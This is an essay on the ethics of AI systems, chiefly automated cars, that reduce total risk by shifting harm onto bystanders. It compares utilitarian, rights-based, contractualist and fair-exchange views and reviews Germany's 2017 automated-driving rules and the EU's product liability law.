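# Non-harm as a principle for AI: whether risks may be reduced by shifting harm onto others

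## Harm, risk and third parties: the terms of the question

Non-harm, which doctors and bioethicists call non-maleficence, is the principle that people ought not to injure others. In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to those who build, test and release AI systems. The principle is easy to follow when a safety measure only makes people safer. It is unclear whether the principle permits the many measures that also make someone else less safe, usually someone who had no say in the decision.

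Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, takes an example from a patent on automated driving. A driverless car is in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise the total danger, the software moves it slightly away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Nobody would notice this on a single trip, but over millions of miles Goodall expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. This "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent", he writes, and it seems unfair even if it proves legal. He thinks the public might still accept it if the makers disclosed how the software apportions risk and justified this coherently.

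### Harm and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's life, health, property or other interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Death and injury are the clear cases, but lost savings and lasting distress count too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its statistical expectation value, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Risk analysts mostly mean the expectation value, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This usage entered their field with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. In Goodall's illustration, a reactor has a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, so the risk is 0.0001 × 10,000, or one expected death.

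The same arithmetic works person by person. If person $i$ faces several possible harms $k$, each with probability $p_{ik}$ and severity $s_{ik}$, her risk is

$$r_i = \sum_k p_{ik}\, s_{ik}$$

and net risk is the sum of $r_i$ over everyone, without regard to who suffers the harm. Some invented figures for the freeway show what the sum leaves out. Suppose that with the driverless car in the centre of its lane, the people inside it face 10 units of expected harm, the truck driver 2 and the driver of the small car 3, which makes 15. After the shift they face 7, 1 and 5, which makes 13. Net risk has gone down by 2 units, and the risk to the driver of the small car has gone up by 2. An engineer who looks only at the totals sees an improvement of about 13% and nothing else.

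A third party is someone exposed to a system's risk who neither runs the system nor chose to use it. The driver of the small car is a third party, but a passenger in the driverless car is not, because she chose to get in.

Moving the car towards the third party is a risk imposition, an act that raises another person's chance of being harmed, whether or not harm follows. Suppose an official decides not to reinforce a bridge and sends one very heavy transport over it, with a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. Judging the decision purely by its outcome would make it right, which is contrary to common moral intuitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Intention also matters. Throwing a brick down on a person is a different act from throwing one off a tall building without first checking whether anyone is below, and a probability calculation does not obviously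 capture the difference. The designers of the lane-keeping software are closer to the careless thrower than to the one who aims at a person, but unlike the careless thrower, they checked and knew who would be put at risk.

### Moving a risk and removing it

A risk transfer is a change that lowers risk for one group and raises it for another. The idea comes from the study of regulation. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple observed that a health or safety rule can reduce risk or merely shift it from one technology or risk bearer to another. He thought that many rules, perhaps most, reduce risk without conspicuously shifting it.

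John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out terms for such side effects in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, which Esty reviewed in *What's the Risk in Risk?* In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure creates. Graham and Wiener classify a countervailing risk by whether it is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

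| | Falls on the same people | Falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of danger** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of danger** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Putting less chlorine in drinking water is a substitution, since the people who drink the water gain some protection from cancer but lose some protection from infection. It is a transfer when a well-organised neighbourhood fights off an incinerator and the operator builds it in a poorer district with less political influence. Cleaning up a toxic waste site is a transformation, because it protects residents from poison but exposes workers to accidents. For the ethical question, whether the risk moves to other people (the table's columns) matters more than whether the type of risk changes (its rows), and "risk transfer" in the broad sense covers the whole right-hand column. Graham and Wiener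 explain that regulators overlook these cases in particular because the people who receive the new danger often live or work outside the regulator's remit, and so become an "omitted voice".

Some measures remove danger without shifting it onto anyone else. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, uses airbags to show how these differ from measures that transfer risk. According to the American road-safety regulator, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by 1997. If engineers weakened or disconnected the airbags, fewer children would die, but fewer adults would survive crashes. Wiener describes this as moving along a curve on which more protection for one group means less for the other. A "smart" airbag would shift the whole curve outward, saving more adults and killing fewer children. A theory of when risk transfer is permissible is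 needed only where such a design has not yet been invented, cannot be invented, or is not available at reasonable cost.

Insurers use "risk transfer" to mean moving the cost of a loss, as when a taxi firm pays a premium and the insurer pays the claims. If a taxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, insurance may make sure that she gets money, which can bear on whether the firm treated her fairly, but it does not change who gets hurt. Goodall makes a related point about the $9.4 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death. The figure is for choosing among safety improvements when nobody knows who will die, and does not entitle anyone to kill a person in exchange for paying that amount.

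### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

Whether a transfer is objectionable depends on more than its size. Sven Ove Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) gives a procedure for judging this. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it, and those who make the decision. One person can hold several roles. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and afterwards weighs risk against benefit for each individual and examines how both are distributed. Here, a problematic role combination means a distribution in which some group bears risk without adequate benefit, compensation or say in the decision.

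Take one fixed risk, a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from an experimental driverless car, and vary only the roles.

| Person exposed | Who benefits | Who decides | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer alone in her own car on a closed track | The engineer | The engineer | Whether she is being prudent |
| A passenger who books a ride | The passenger and the company | The company sets the risk; the passenger chooses to ride | Whether she knew what she was accepting |
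| A pedestrian who rides on other days | The pedestrian, other passengers and the company | The company and its regulator | Whether her gain as a rider covers her risk on foot |
| A pedestrian who never rides | Passengers and the company | The company and its regulator | Whether anyone may impose the risk on her at all |

The number is the same in every row, so a calculation of net risk would treat the rows alike. Yet hardly anyone would want to stop the engineer, while the last pedestrian, unlike the engineer, is owed an answer to her complaint. There may be a good answer, such as that the cars make her street safer than it was, or that she voted for the council that let them in.

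The roles also matter to residual risk, the risk that remains after designers have applied their safety measures. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) trace how two official texts on AI handle it. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls on organisations to document residual risks, including those to affected communities, and to compare them with a stated tolerance. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Neither text fully defines "acceptable". Van Lier and colleagues argue that the amount of risk alone cannot determine what is acceptable, because a system might endanger only a few people but put the entire burden on workers or vulnerable users. They would also consider who bears the risk, who has the power to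 accept it and who can obtain protection or redress.

Developers in many industries set out this judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "acceptably" safe. The makers of the lane-shifting car could write a safety case that correctly showed a fall in net risk without ever mentioning small cars.

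### Where the principle comes from

The oldest source of the non-harm principle is medicine. A passage in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* tells the physician to do good or to do no harm. The Latin phrase *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm", seems to date only from the nineteenth century. Doctors do not, and could not, treat it as a ban on dangerous treatment. Wiener cites a study of over 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Where these risks are tolerable, it is mostly because the patient who bears them also stands to benefit from the treatment and has agreed to it. This is a reason for caution about applying the maxim to technologies whose risks fall on bystanders.

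International law has a rule against transferring harm. Under Article 195 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in Part XII, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, states that take measures against marine pollution must not "transfer, directly or indirectly, damage or hazards from one area to another", nor turn one type of pollution into another. These two prohibitions match the right-hand and lower parts of Graham and Wiener's table fairly well. Under Article 194, states must use the best practicable means "in accordance with their capabilities", but Article 195 has no such qualification, no minimum amount and no exception for a state that pays compensation. However, its first half covers transfers between areas, so a measure that moved a hazard from one group of people to another along the same stretch of coast would not obviously fall under it.

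For AI, the best-known statement is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's General Conference adopted in November 2021 and which member states apply voluntarily. Under its principle of "Proportionality and Do No Harm", nothing done in the life cycle of an AI system may exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and where people, communities or the environment could be harmed, those responsible should assess the risk and take measures to prevent the harm. An earlier paragraph is more absolute: "No human being or human community should be harmed or subordinated" in any phase of that life cycle, whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally. But UNESCO also concedes that its values and principles may conflict in practice, and calls for a contextual assessment guided by proportionality and human rights when they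 do. None of these passages deals with a measure that protects some people by endangering others, so the maker of the lane-shifting car could cite the proportionality principle even though a critic could cite the statement that no human being should be harmed.

### Strict, conditional and weak versions

The disagreement becomes easier to follow once the principle is split into versions that give different verdicts.

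The strict version forbids raising anyone's risk, so in the earlier formula $r_i$ may not go up for any person $i$, however much it goes down for others. This naturally extends a right not to be harmed into a right not to have harm made more likely. Taken literally, it would forbid driving a car near other people, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats protection from risk as a right that other considerations can sometimes override.

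The conditional version allows raising a person's risk only on some condition, usually that she benefits, consents or is compensated. Hansson's form of it permits exposing her to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, may expose one another to small risks because they all benefit from being able to drive to work. Imposing risk on the workers at the toxic waste site might also be permissible, since Wiener remarks that they may take on their risk more voluntarily than the residents do, and with better compensation. Imposing it on someone who gains nothing and never agreed would not be, even if the total benefit were very large.

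The weak version treats the transfer as a cost that a large enough gain can outweigh. Let $G$ be the fall in net risk and $T$ the total increase in risk for those who end up worse off. The measure is permissible if

$$G \geq \lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ (lambda) expresses how much it counts against a measure that it moves risk onto people. At $\lambda = 0$ the transfer costs nothing extra and any fall in net risk will do. Wiener's own rule is close to this: he rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects", and would maximise the difference between the risk that a measure removes and the risk that it creates. As $\lambda$ grows the weak version approaches the strict one, because no finite gain is then enough.

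With the invented freeway figures, $G$ and $T$ are both 2. The strict version rules out the lane shift, and the weak version allows it if $\lambda$ is 1 or less. Under the conditional version, the figures are not enough to decide. The answer depends on whether drivers of small cars get anything from driverless cars that makes up for the extra 2 units, or whether anyone asked them.

All of this presupposes a baseline for comparison. The small car's driver is worse off than she would be if the same driverless car kept to the centre of its lane. But even after the shift, she may be better off than she would be if a human, who might be tired or drunk, were driving in that lane. If so, $T$ is zero on that baseline, and the lane shift satisfies even the strict version of the principle. Two people who use different baselines can therefore disagree about whether anyone's risk went up, even if they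 agree on every probability and on which version of the principle is correct.

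## Whether total risk may be lowered by raising some people's risk

The lane shift moves a small amount of risk from one driver to another. If every car in a country ran such software, it could change how many people die on the roads and who dies. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, imagines an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and writes that it "may not be acceptable, even though 900 net lives are saved". His reason is that no class of road user should benefit at the expense of another. Patrick Lin had made the same point about cyclists, according to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, repeat Goodall's example and conclude that a fall in total harm is necessary but not sufficient for public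 acceptance.

Buses already come close to this pattern. By Goodall's count, American bus passengers died at a rate of 0.015 per 100 million person-miles between 2008 and 2017, compared with 0.28 for people in cars. But buses killed 1.6 people outside them per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice as many as cars did. Hardly anyone objects to buses on this ground, and the comparison is a little misleading because buses carry more people and run in dense cities. Per hour on the road, buses killed slightly fewer people outside them than cars did.

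Goodall's totals leave open how the risk is spread over individual people, and most of the philosophical positions depend on that. Suppose, then, that a country has 100 million people. All of them walk, 90 million of them also ride in the new cars, and the extra danger on foot is the same for everyone. The yearly changes would be these:

| | 90 million riders | 10 million non-riders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
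| Deaths inside cars | 1,000 fewer | no change | 1,000 fewer |
| Deaths on foot | 90 more | 10 more | 100 more |
| All deaths | 910 fewer | 10 more | 900 fewer |
| Change in each person's risk | down about 10 in a million | up 1 in a million | |

About 90 of the 100 additional pedestrians who die are people who also ride in the cars and whose overall chance of dying had gone down, while the other 10 or so come from the group that gains nothing. Goodall counts by class of road user, which makes the transfer 100 deaths, whereas counting person by person makes it 10. Someone who holds the weak version of the non-harm principle, and counts each transferred death 20 times over, would reject the cars on the first count (900 is less than 2,000) and accept them on the second (900 is more than 200).

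In one variation of the story, all 100 million people ride and the totals stay the same, so each person's risk falls by 9 in a million. In another, the software fails to recognise 100 particular people, perhaps because of how they walk, and someone could list their names before the cars go on sale.

### Adding up the harms

A utilitarian adds up the expected harms and chooses the option with the best total. The cars save a net 900 lives, whether or not everyone rides in them and whether or not anyone can name the victims. Counting years of life instead would not easily change this. Even if the occupants had only ten years left and the pedestrians were children with seventy, 10,000 years of life would be saved and 7,000 lost. But if the manufacturer could write software that saved 950 occupants and killed no additional pedestrians, a utilitarian would require that software instead.

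Total risk can also be summed over time, which permits raising some people's risk in many more cases. Koopman and Widen point out that a company that releases immature vehicles now, to learn from their crashes, moves risk from future road users to present ones. If the future gains are large enough, a utilitarian should accept even a temporary rise in total deaths. They call such a decision ethically controversial and add that nobody knows how far to discount benefits that may never arrive.

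In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a related test, which a change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. At the American government's figure of $9.4 million per prevented death, an extra risk of 1 in a million costs each non-rider $9.40 a year, or $94 million for all of them. The cars pass the test easily, because the riders gain about $8.6 billion and a levy of a little over a dollar a year on each rider would cover the non-riders' whole loss.

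However, the test does not require anyone to pay the levy. The non-riders are left worse off, even though the riders could have afforded to compensate them. The result also depends on the monetary value analysts assign to a life. The government uses the same figure for everybody, but if analysts used what each person would pay for safety, a poor pedestrian's risk would count for less than a rich passenger's.

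The Kaldor-Hicks verdict can reverse if we know in advance who will die. A person may accept $9.40 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, but, as John Broome argued in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), hardly anyone would accept any sum for certain death. The winners then could not compensate the losers, even though the number of deaths is the same. An idea in Goodall's earlier paper on risk management would have a similar effect. He proposes that the value software puts on a person's life should rise steeply, rather than in proportion, as that person's death becomes more likely.

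### Rights against being put at risk

Robert Nozick objected to adding up gains and losses across people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much it would benefit others. On this view, a society is not a single organism that can give up one part to save another. The pedestrian who dies loses the only life she has, and the survival of the 1,000 passengers does not compensate her.

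Nozick saw that this does not settle the case against the cars, because the company does not kill any particular pedestrian for certain. It raises her chance of dying by 1 in a million. He could find no principled way, within the natural rights tradition, to decide how high a chance of killing someone must be before it is wrong to impose it. The cars would be permitted if the threshold were 1 in 100,000 and prohibited if it were 1 in 10 million, and a right not to be killed gives no reason by itself to choose either.

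Nozick therefore considered whether compensation could make a risky act permissible. Society might forbid the act, permit it if the person who acts pays those he actually harms, or permit it if he pays everyone he exposes, harmed or not. For the cars, the second option means paying about 100 families a year. The third means sending $9.40 to each pedestrian, and finding and paying 100 million people might well cost more than the payments themselves. Nozick worried that paying only the injured would leave fear uncompensated. If anyone could lawfully break arms as long as he paid for them, people would be afraid even if their own arms were never broken, and nobody would owe them anything for that fear. This is a serious objection to allowing assault for a fixed price, but a weaker one to allowing a 1 in a million danger that most pedestrians would never notice.

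If the company has the list of names, the threshold problem no longer arises. The company would be sending out cars that it knows will kill these 100 people, so Nozick's limits apply in full. If everyone rides, a defender of rights still cannot directly approve the cars, because a person's gain as a passenger does not simply offset a wrong done to that person as a pedestrian. The defender would need the person's consent, or an argument that risks this small violate no right.

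### Justifying the cars to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also rules out adding up claims, but it gives more guidance about risk. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is right if one can justify it to each person affected, and that people may object only on their own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of Ann, who will die without treatment, when the same effort could instead spare any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if there were enough headaches. A contractualist compares her complaint with each of the others, one at a time, and finds hers stronger in every case.

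Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when an act is risky. Ex ante contractualists, following Johann Frick, look at each person's prospects before the act, so a complaint about a 1% chance of death is 1% as strong as a complaint about certain death. Ex post contractualists look at how things will turn out. If someone will certainly die, that person has a full-strength complaint, even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

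Frick's main example, which Rüger reports, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of several vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If death is worth 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the paralysing vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one of the children, whichever child that was, would therefore choose the risky one. Frick concludes that we may use the risky vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die, because we can tell each child that we did what was best for her given what we knew. An ex post contractualist has to choose the paralysing vaccine, since a complaint about death outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg.

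If everyone rides, Frick's argument applies fully to the cars. Each person's risk falls by 9 in a million, and the company can tell each of them this, including the 100 who later die on foot. In the original case, it cannot say this to the 10 million non-riders. But ex ante contractualism still permits the cars, because a non-rider's complaint against them concerns a risk of 1 in a million, while a rider's complaint against keeping them off the road concerns about 10 in a million and is ten times as strong. In the case with the list of names, the verdict reverses, because the people on the list have a complaint about certain death and no rider has a comparable complaint.

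Ex post contractualism gives a less obvious result. If the cars go on sale, some pedestrians will die who would have lived, and if they do not, some passengers will. The strongest complaint on each side is about death, and Scanlon allowed numbers to break such a tie, which would favour the cars by 1,000 to 100. Someone who thinks that killing a person is worse than failing to save her would say there is no tie, and would forbid the cars. Knowing who the victims are makes no difference here, but the kind of benefit does. Suppose the cars saved no lives and only gave each rider an extra hour a week. An ex post contractualist would have to ban them over a single pedestrian's death, while an ex ante contractualist might well decide that the hours were worth a risk of 1 in a million.

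Frick's view therefore copes better with everyday risks, and Scanlon himself has since moved towards it. Rüger thinks it has unacceptable implications in other cases. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot Zeta, whose box is too thin to save her, or fire at the other 25, who would survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If you know that Zeta is in the thin box, both kinds of contractualist save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any of the 26 could be in the thin one. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if the villain fires at the thin box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on Frick's view you should let one of them die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and I suspect most hostages would agree with him.

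The same thing can happen with the cars. Suppose the company loses its list of 100 names when a server fails. The same 100 people will die, but on Frick's view the cars have gone from forbidden to permissible. Frick has a partial answer, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would require more than people can justifiably be expected to spend. A company that could cheaply discover whom its sensors miss would not be excused for failing to look. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker happens to know. People whom the software is already bound to miss would then have a full complaint with or without a list. Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist.

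In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) assesses ex ante contractualism more modestly. He considers conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and finds that the theory matches people's intuitions in many such cases but perhaps cannot match all of them. He thinks it identifies important considerations but is not a complete ethics of risk.

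### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's condition, that exposure must work to the exposed person's own advantage, protects the non-riders more than Frick's view does, because someone else's stronger complaint is not enough to justify exposing them. Goodall quotes seven questions that Hansson thinks a decision-maker should answer, and for the 10 million non-riders the answers mostly count against exposing them. They get no benefit from their exposure and did not choose it. Few of them have the relevant information, and some are small children whom nobody could consult. The company that made the decision profits from it.

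Another of the seven questions is whether redistribution or compensation could make the arrangement less unfair, and here it probably could. The levy of about a dollar per rider would raise $94 million a year for safer crossings. If the crossings cut the risk of walking by more than 1 in a million, the non-riders would be safer overall and Hansson could approve the cars.

If everyone rides, the cars look acceptable on Hansson's view too, but some people still lose even though the typical person gains. The typical person gains 10 in a million as a passenger and loses 1 as a pedestrian. Someone who walks as much but takes only a twentieth as many rides gains 0.5 and loses 1. Hansson would want to know whether she gets something else from the system, such as faster ambulances or cheaper deliveries. His view is most open to abuse here, because a company that may count any benefit from anywhere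 in society can make almost any risk look like part of a fair exchange. The people on the list of names are an easier case, because no ordinary benefit makes certain death work to their advantage.

### Whether a ban on imposing risk would forbid driving

The strict version of the principle would protect the non-riders completely, but it would also forbid ordinary driving. By Goodall's figures, American cars kill about 0.8 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year therefore has about a 1 in 12,500 chance each year of being in a crash that kills someone outside her car. This risk falls on everyone she passes, and almost none of them agreed to it. The same reasoning would rule out flying over houses or lighting a gas stove in a block of flats, a problem philosophers call the paralysis objection.

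The simplest reply is that very small risks do not count. The driver adds far less than 1 in a million to the risk of any one pedestrian, so she may drive. But a million small risks can add up to a death. The cars in Goodall's example impose a risk of only 1 in a million on each non-rider, yet about ten non-riders die every year. A company could also divide a large risk into many small ones by treating each software update as a separate act.

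A better reply is that people have a right only against careless risks. Koopman and Widen use the legal definition of negligence, which is taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would have taken. This would permit careful driving but rule out drunk driving. Using recordings of about 3,500 American drivers, Goodall estimates that people who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious crash 13.5 times per million miles, including minor bumps, compared with 20.2 for drivers in general.

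But what counts as careful depends on the alternatives. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) compares driving a conventional car when safer automated ones exist to driving drunk when one could drive sober. On this argument, ordinary driving would become impermissible, and a ban on selling new conventional cars would become justified for much the same reasons people give for compulsory vaccination. So this reply permits driving for now, but it relies on comparing harms and benefits, which the strict version was supposed to rule out.

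It also makes the cause of the 100 pedestrian deaths important. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, where every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Negligence causes these deaths even though nobody's risk has gone up. In Goodall's example, by contrast, the software might drive as carefully as any prudent person, and more pedestrians might still die because cheap rides put more cars on the road.

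Hansson answers the paralysis objection by appealing to the reciprocity among drivers. This answer works less well for someone who only walks, because every passing car endangers her and she imposes almost no danger in return. She is in the same position as the 10 million non-riders. If their complaint against automated cars is valid, a similar complaint was probably valid against the cars that people drive today.

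### Ducking, shielding and redirecting

In the case discussed so far, the extra danger to pedestrians is a side effect that the company foresees. Software could also be designed to protect passengers by directing danger towards someone else. Whether that is worse depends partly on how the software does it.

Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen discuss a pair of cases of this kind in *Ducking Harm* (1988). A gunman fires at you, and if you step aside, the bullet will kill the stranger behind you. Most people think you may step aside but may not grab the stranger and hold him in front of you, although in both cases he dies, you live, and you knew what would happen. One explanation is that only the person who uses a shield needs the stranger, since stepping aside would work just as well if he weren't there.

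By this test, an automated car that pulls out of the path of a runaway truck is ducking, even if the truck goes on to hit a cyclist. A car that moves behind the cyclist so that the truck will hit him first is using him as a shield. Most real manoeuvres are neither. If a car swerves off the road to avoid a truck and runs over a pedestrian, the pedestrian is not a shield, because the car would have been better off with an empty pavement. But a person who ducks leaves the bullet on its course, whereas the swerving car itself kills the pedestrian, so the permission to duck does not obviously cover the swerve.

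*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) defends a principle of fairness that is relevant to the same manoeuvres. It rules out programming a car to systematically favour its own occupants over people in other vehicles. If programming like this caused the deaths of the 100 pedestrians, their families would have a complaint that they would not have if the only change had been more cars on the road.

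The dispute over redirecting a threat comes from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people would divert it but would refuse to push a large man into its path to stop it. In 1985 Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a bystander who pulls the switch, roughly on the ground that he only makes an existing threat kill fewer people. In 2008 she changed her mind. She argued that if the bystander could also turn the tram onto himself, but would not die to save the five, he may not make the person on the side track die to save them.

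Thomson's later argument fits automated cars better than trams, because a car usually carries someone who could bear the danger. A manufacturer that steers risk towards pedestrians has declined to steer it towards its own customers, who at least chose to get in. Her opponents can answer that the manufacturer is saving 1,000 people, not one passenger, and that refusing to sacrifice oneself does not make it wrong to save the greater number. The disagreement remains open, but neither side thinks that a company may expose outsiders to danger merely because its customers would prefer it.

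### Whether payment makes it permissible

The Minnesota Supreme Court considered a deliberate transfer of harm in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because they had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The court said the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock.

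The decision shows that an act can be permissible and still create a debt, but not that the debt makes the act permissible. The crew could stay at the dock because of the storm. On a calm day, the ship's owner could not have damaged the dock for convenience and then paid for it. The dock owner could also use the $500 to rebuild his dock, whereas no payment can compensate a pedestrian who has died.

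In the case of the cars, the timing of compensation matters. If each non-rider received $9.40 at the start of the year and thought it a fair price, she would have no complaint about her prospects. The winners would have actually compensated the losers, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require, and Hansson and the ex ante contractualists should both be satisfied. It would still be a forced sale unless she could refuse. Compensation paid after an accident does much less for a person who was killed, though it matters a great deal to those with a broken leg or a dependent family. Ex ante contractualists have some difficulty explaining why the injured should get anything. If a risk was in someone's interest when the company imposed it, she had no complaint then, and it is not clear what would give her one later.

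Saving lives elsewhere does not cancel legal liability for causing harm. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes this partly a matter of statute. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the producer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was at fault. This harm includes death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused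 the harm where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, damage to property used only for business, or discrimination and breaches of privacy in themselves, and it exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. Nor does it cover exposure to a risk that never materialises. Most importantly for Goodall's example, the victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If courts decided that a car which saves 900 lives a year meets that standard, the families of the 100 pedestrians would have to seek compensation through motor insurance or national law.

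### One car or a whole fleet

All these positions assume that somebody makes the decision, but with automated systems it is not obvious who does. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act on behalf of its user, who would otherwise have been driving, or on behalf of the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of cars behave. Thoma argues that these two standpoints lead to different decisions about risk, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and the value of a life.

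Thoma's example is a car approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a car that minimises expected deaths changes lanes. She thinks many human drivers would stay, to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Most drivers will face such a choice at most once in their lives.

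A designer decides what every car will do. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with less than a 1% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Staying in lane looked like reasonable caution for one driver, but as a policy for every car it almost certainly kills more people. Thoma argues that, from the designer's standpoint, the car should be risk-neutral and minimize expected deaths.

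Designers could let users choose how cautious their cars are. Reasonable people differ about risk, and a company has no special authority to decide for them. Users are also closer to any harm that results, and may feel responsible for it. But a fleet of cautious cars would kill more people, and it would be unfair to blame the designers for the higher total when they were respecting users' wishes. If the designers impose neutrality instead, it seems equally unfair to blame a user for a manoeuvre she would never have chosen. Imposing neutrality would also give companies and governments control over decisions that millions of drivers used to make separately. Thoma does not think users and designers can simply share responsibility, because someone has to settle which decision is being made before anyone can make it.

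She deliberately sets aside how risks are distributed, but her example looks different when distribution is considered. Changing lanes saves 300 pedestrians and kills 200 people in other cars, who would have been safe if the automated cars had stayed in their lanes. It shifts 200 deaths onto others for a net gain of 100 lives, a far worse ratio than in Goodall's example. A user thinking about one trip sees a 0.1% chance of a crash, but a designer who chooses the lane change knows that about 200 people will die because of it, and roughly which group of road users they will come from.

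## Crash rules for driverless cars

Designers decide how a fleet of driverless cars will behave in a crash long before one happens, so legislators can tell them in advance what they may not program. Engineers have months to write the software, and the licensing authority can refuse to approve the car until they show that it will not save its passengers by running over a bystander. Such rules would achieve little with human drivers, because someone who swerves onto the pavement to avoid a truck has perhaps a second to choose, and a court can only judge her afterwards.

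Whoever writes a rule against sacrificing bystanders has to define who counts as a bystander and how likely the harm must be before the rule applies. A car's software works with estimated positions, speeds and probabilities, so an engineer has to translate words like "sacrifice" into those terms before the car can follow the rule.

### Germany's rules of 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

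Under rule 2, the state may license automated vehicles only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers do. The Commission calls this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually call it positive risk balance. If $h_g$ is the expected harm to a group of road users $g$ with automated vehicles, and $h_g^0$ is the harm to the same group with human drivers, the requirement is

$$\sum_g h_g < \sum_g h_g^0$$

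Under rule 3, risks that technology cannot remove are also no reason to keep the vehicles off the road, provided the balance is fundamentally positive. On its own, this condition would allow Goodall's car, despite the 100 extra pedestrian deaths. Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations", and under rule 5 the vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. But Goodall's car would not clearly break either rule.

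Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not.

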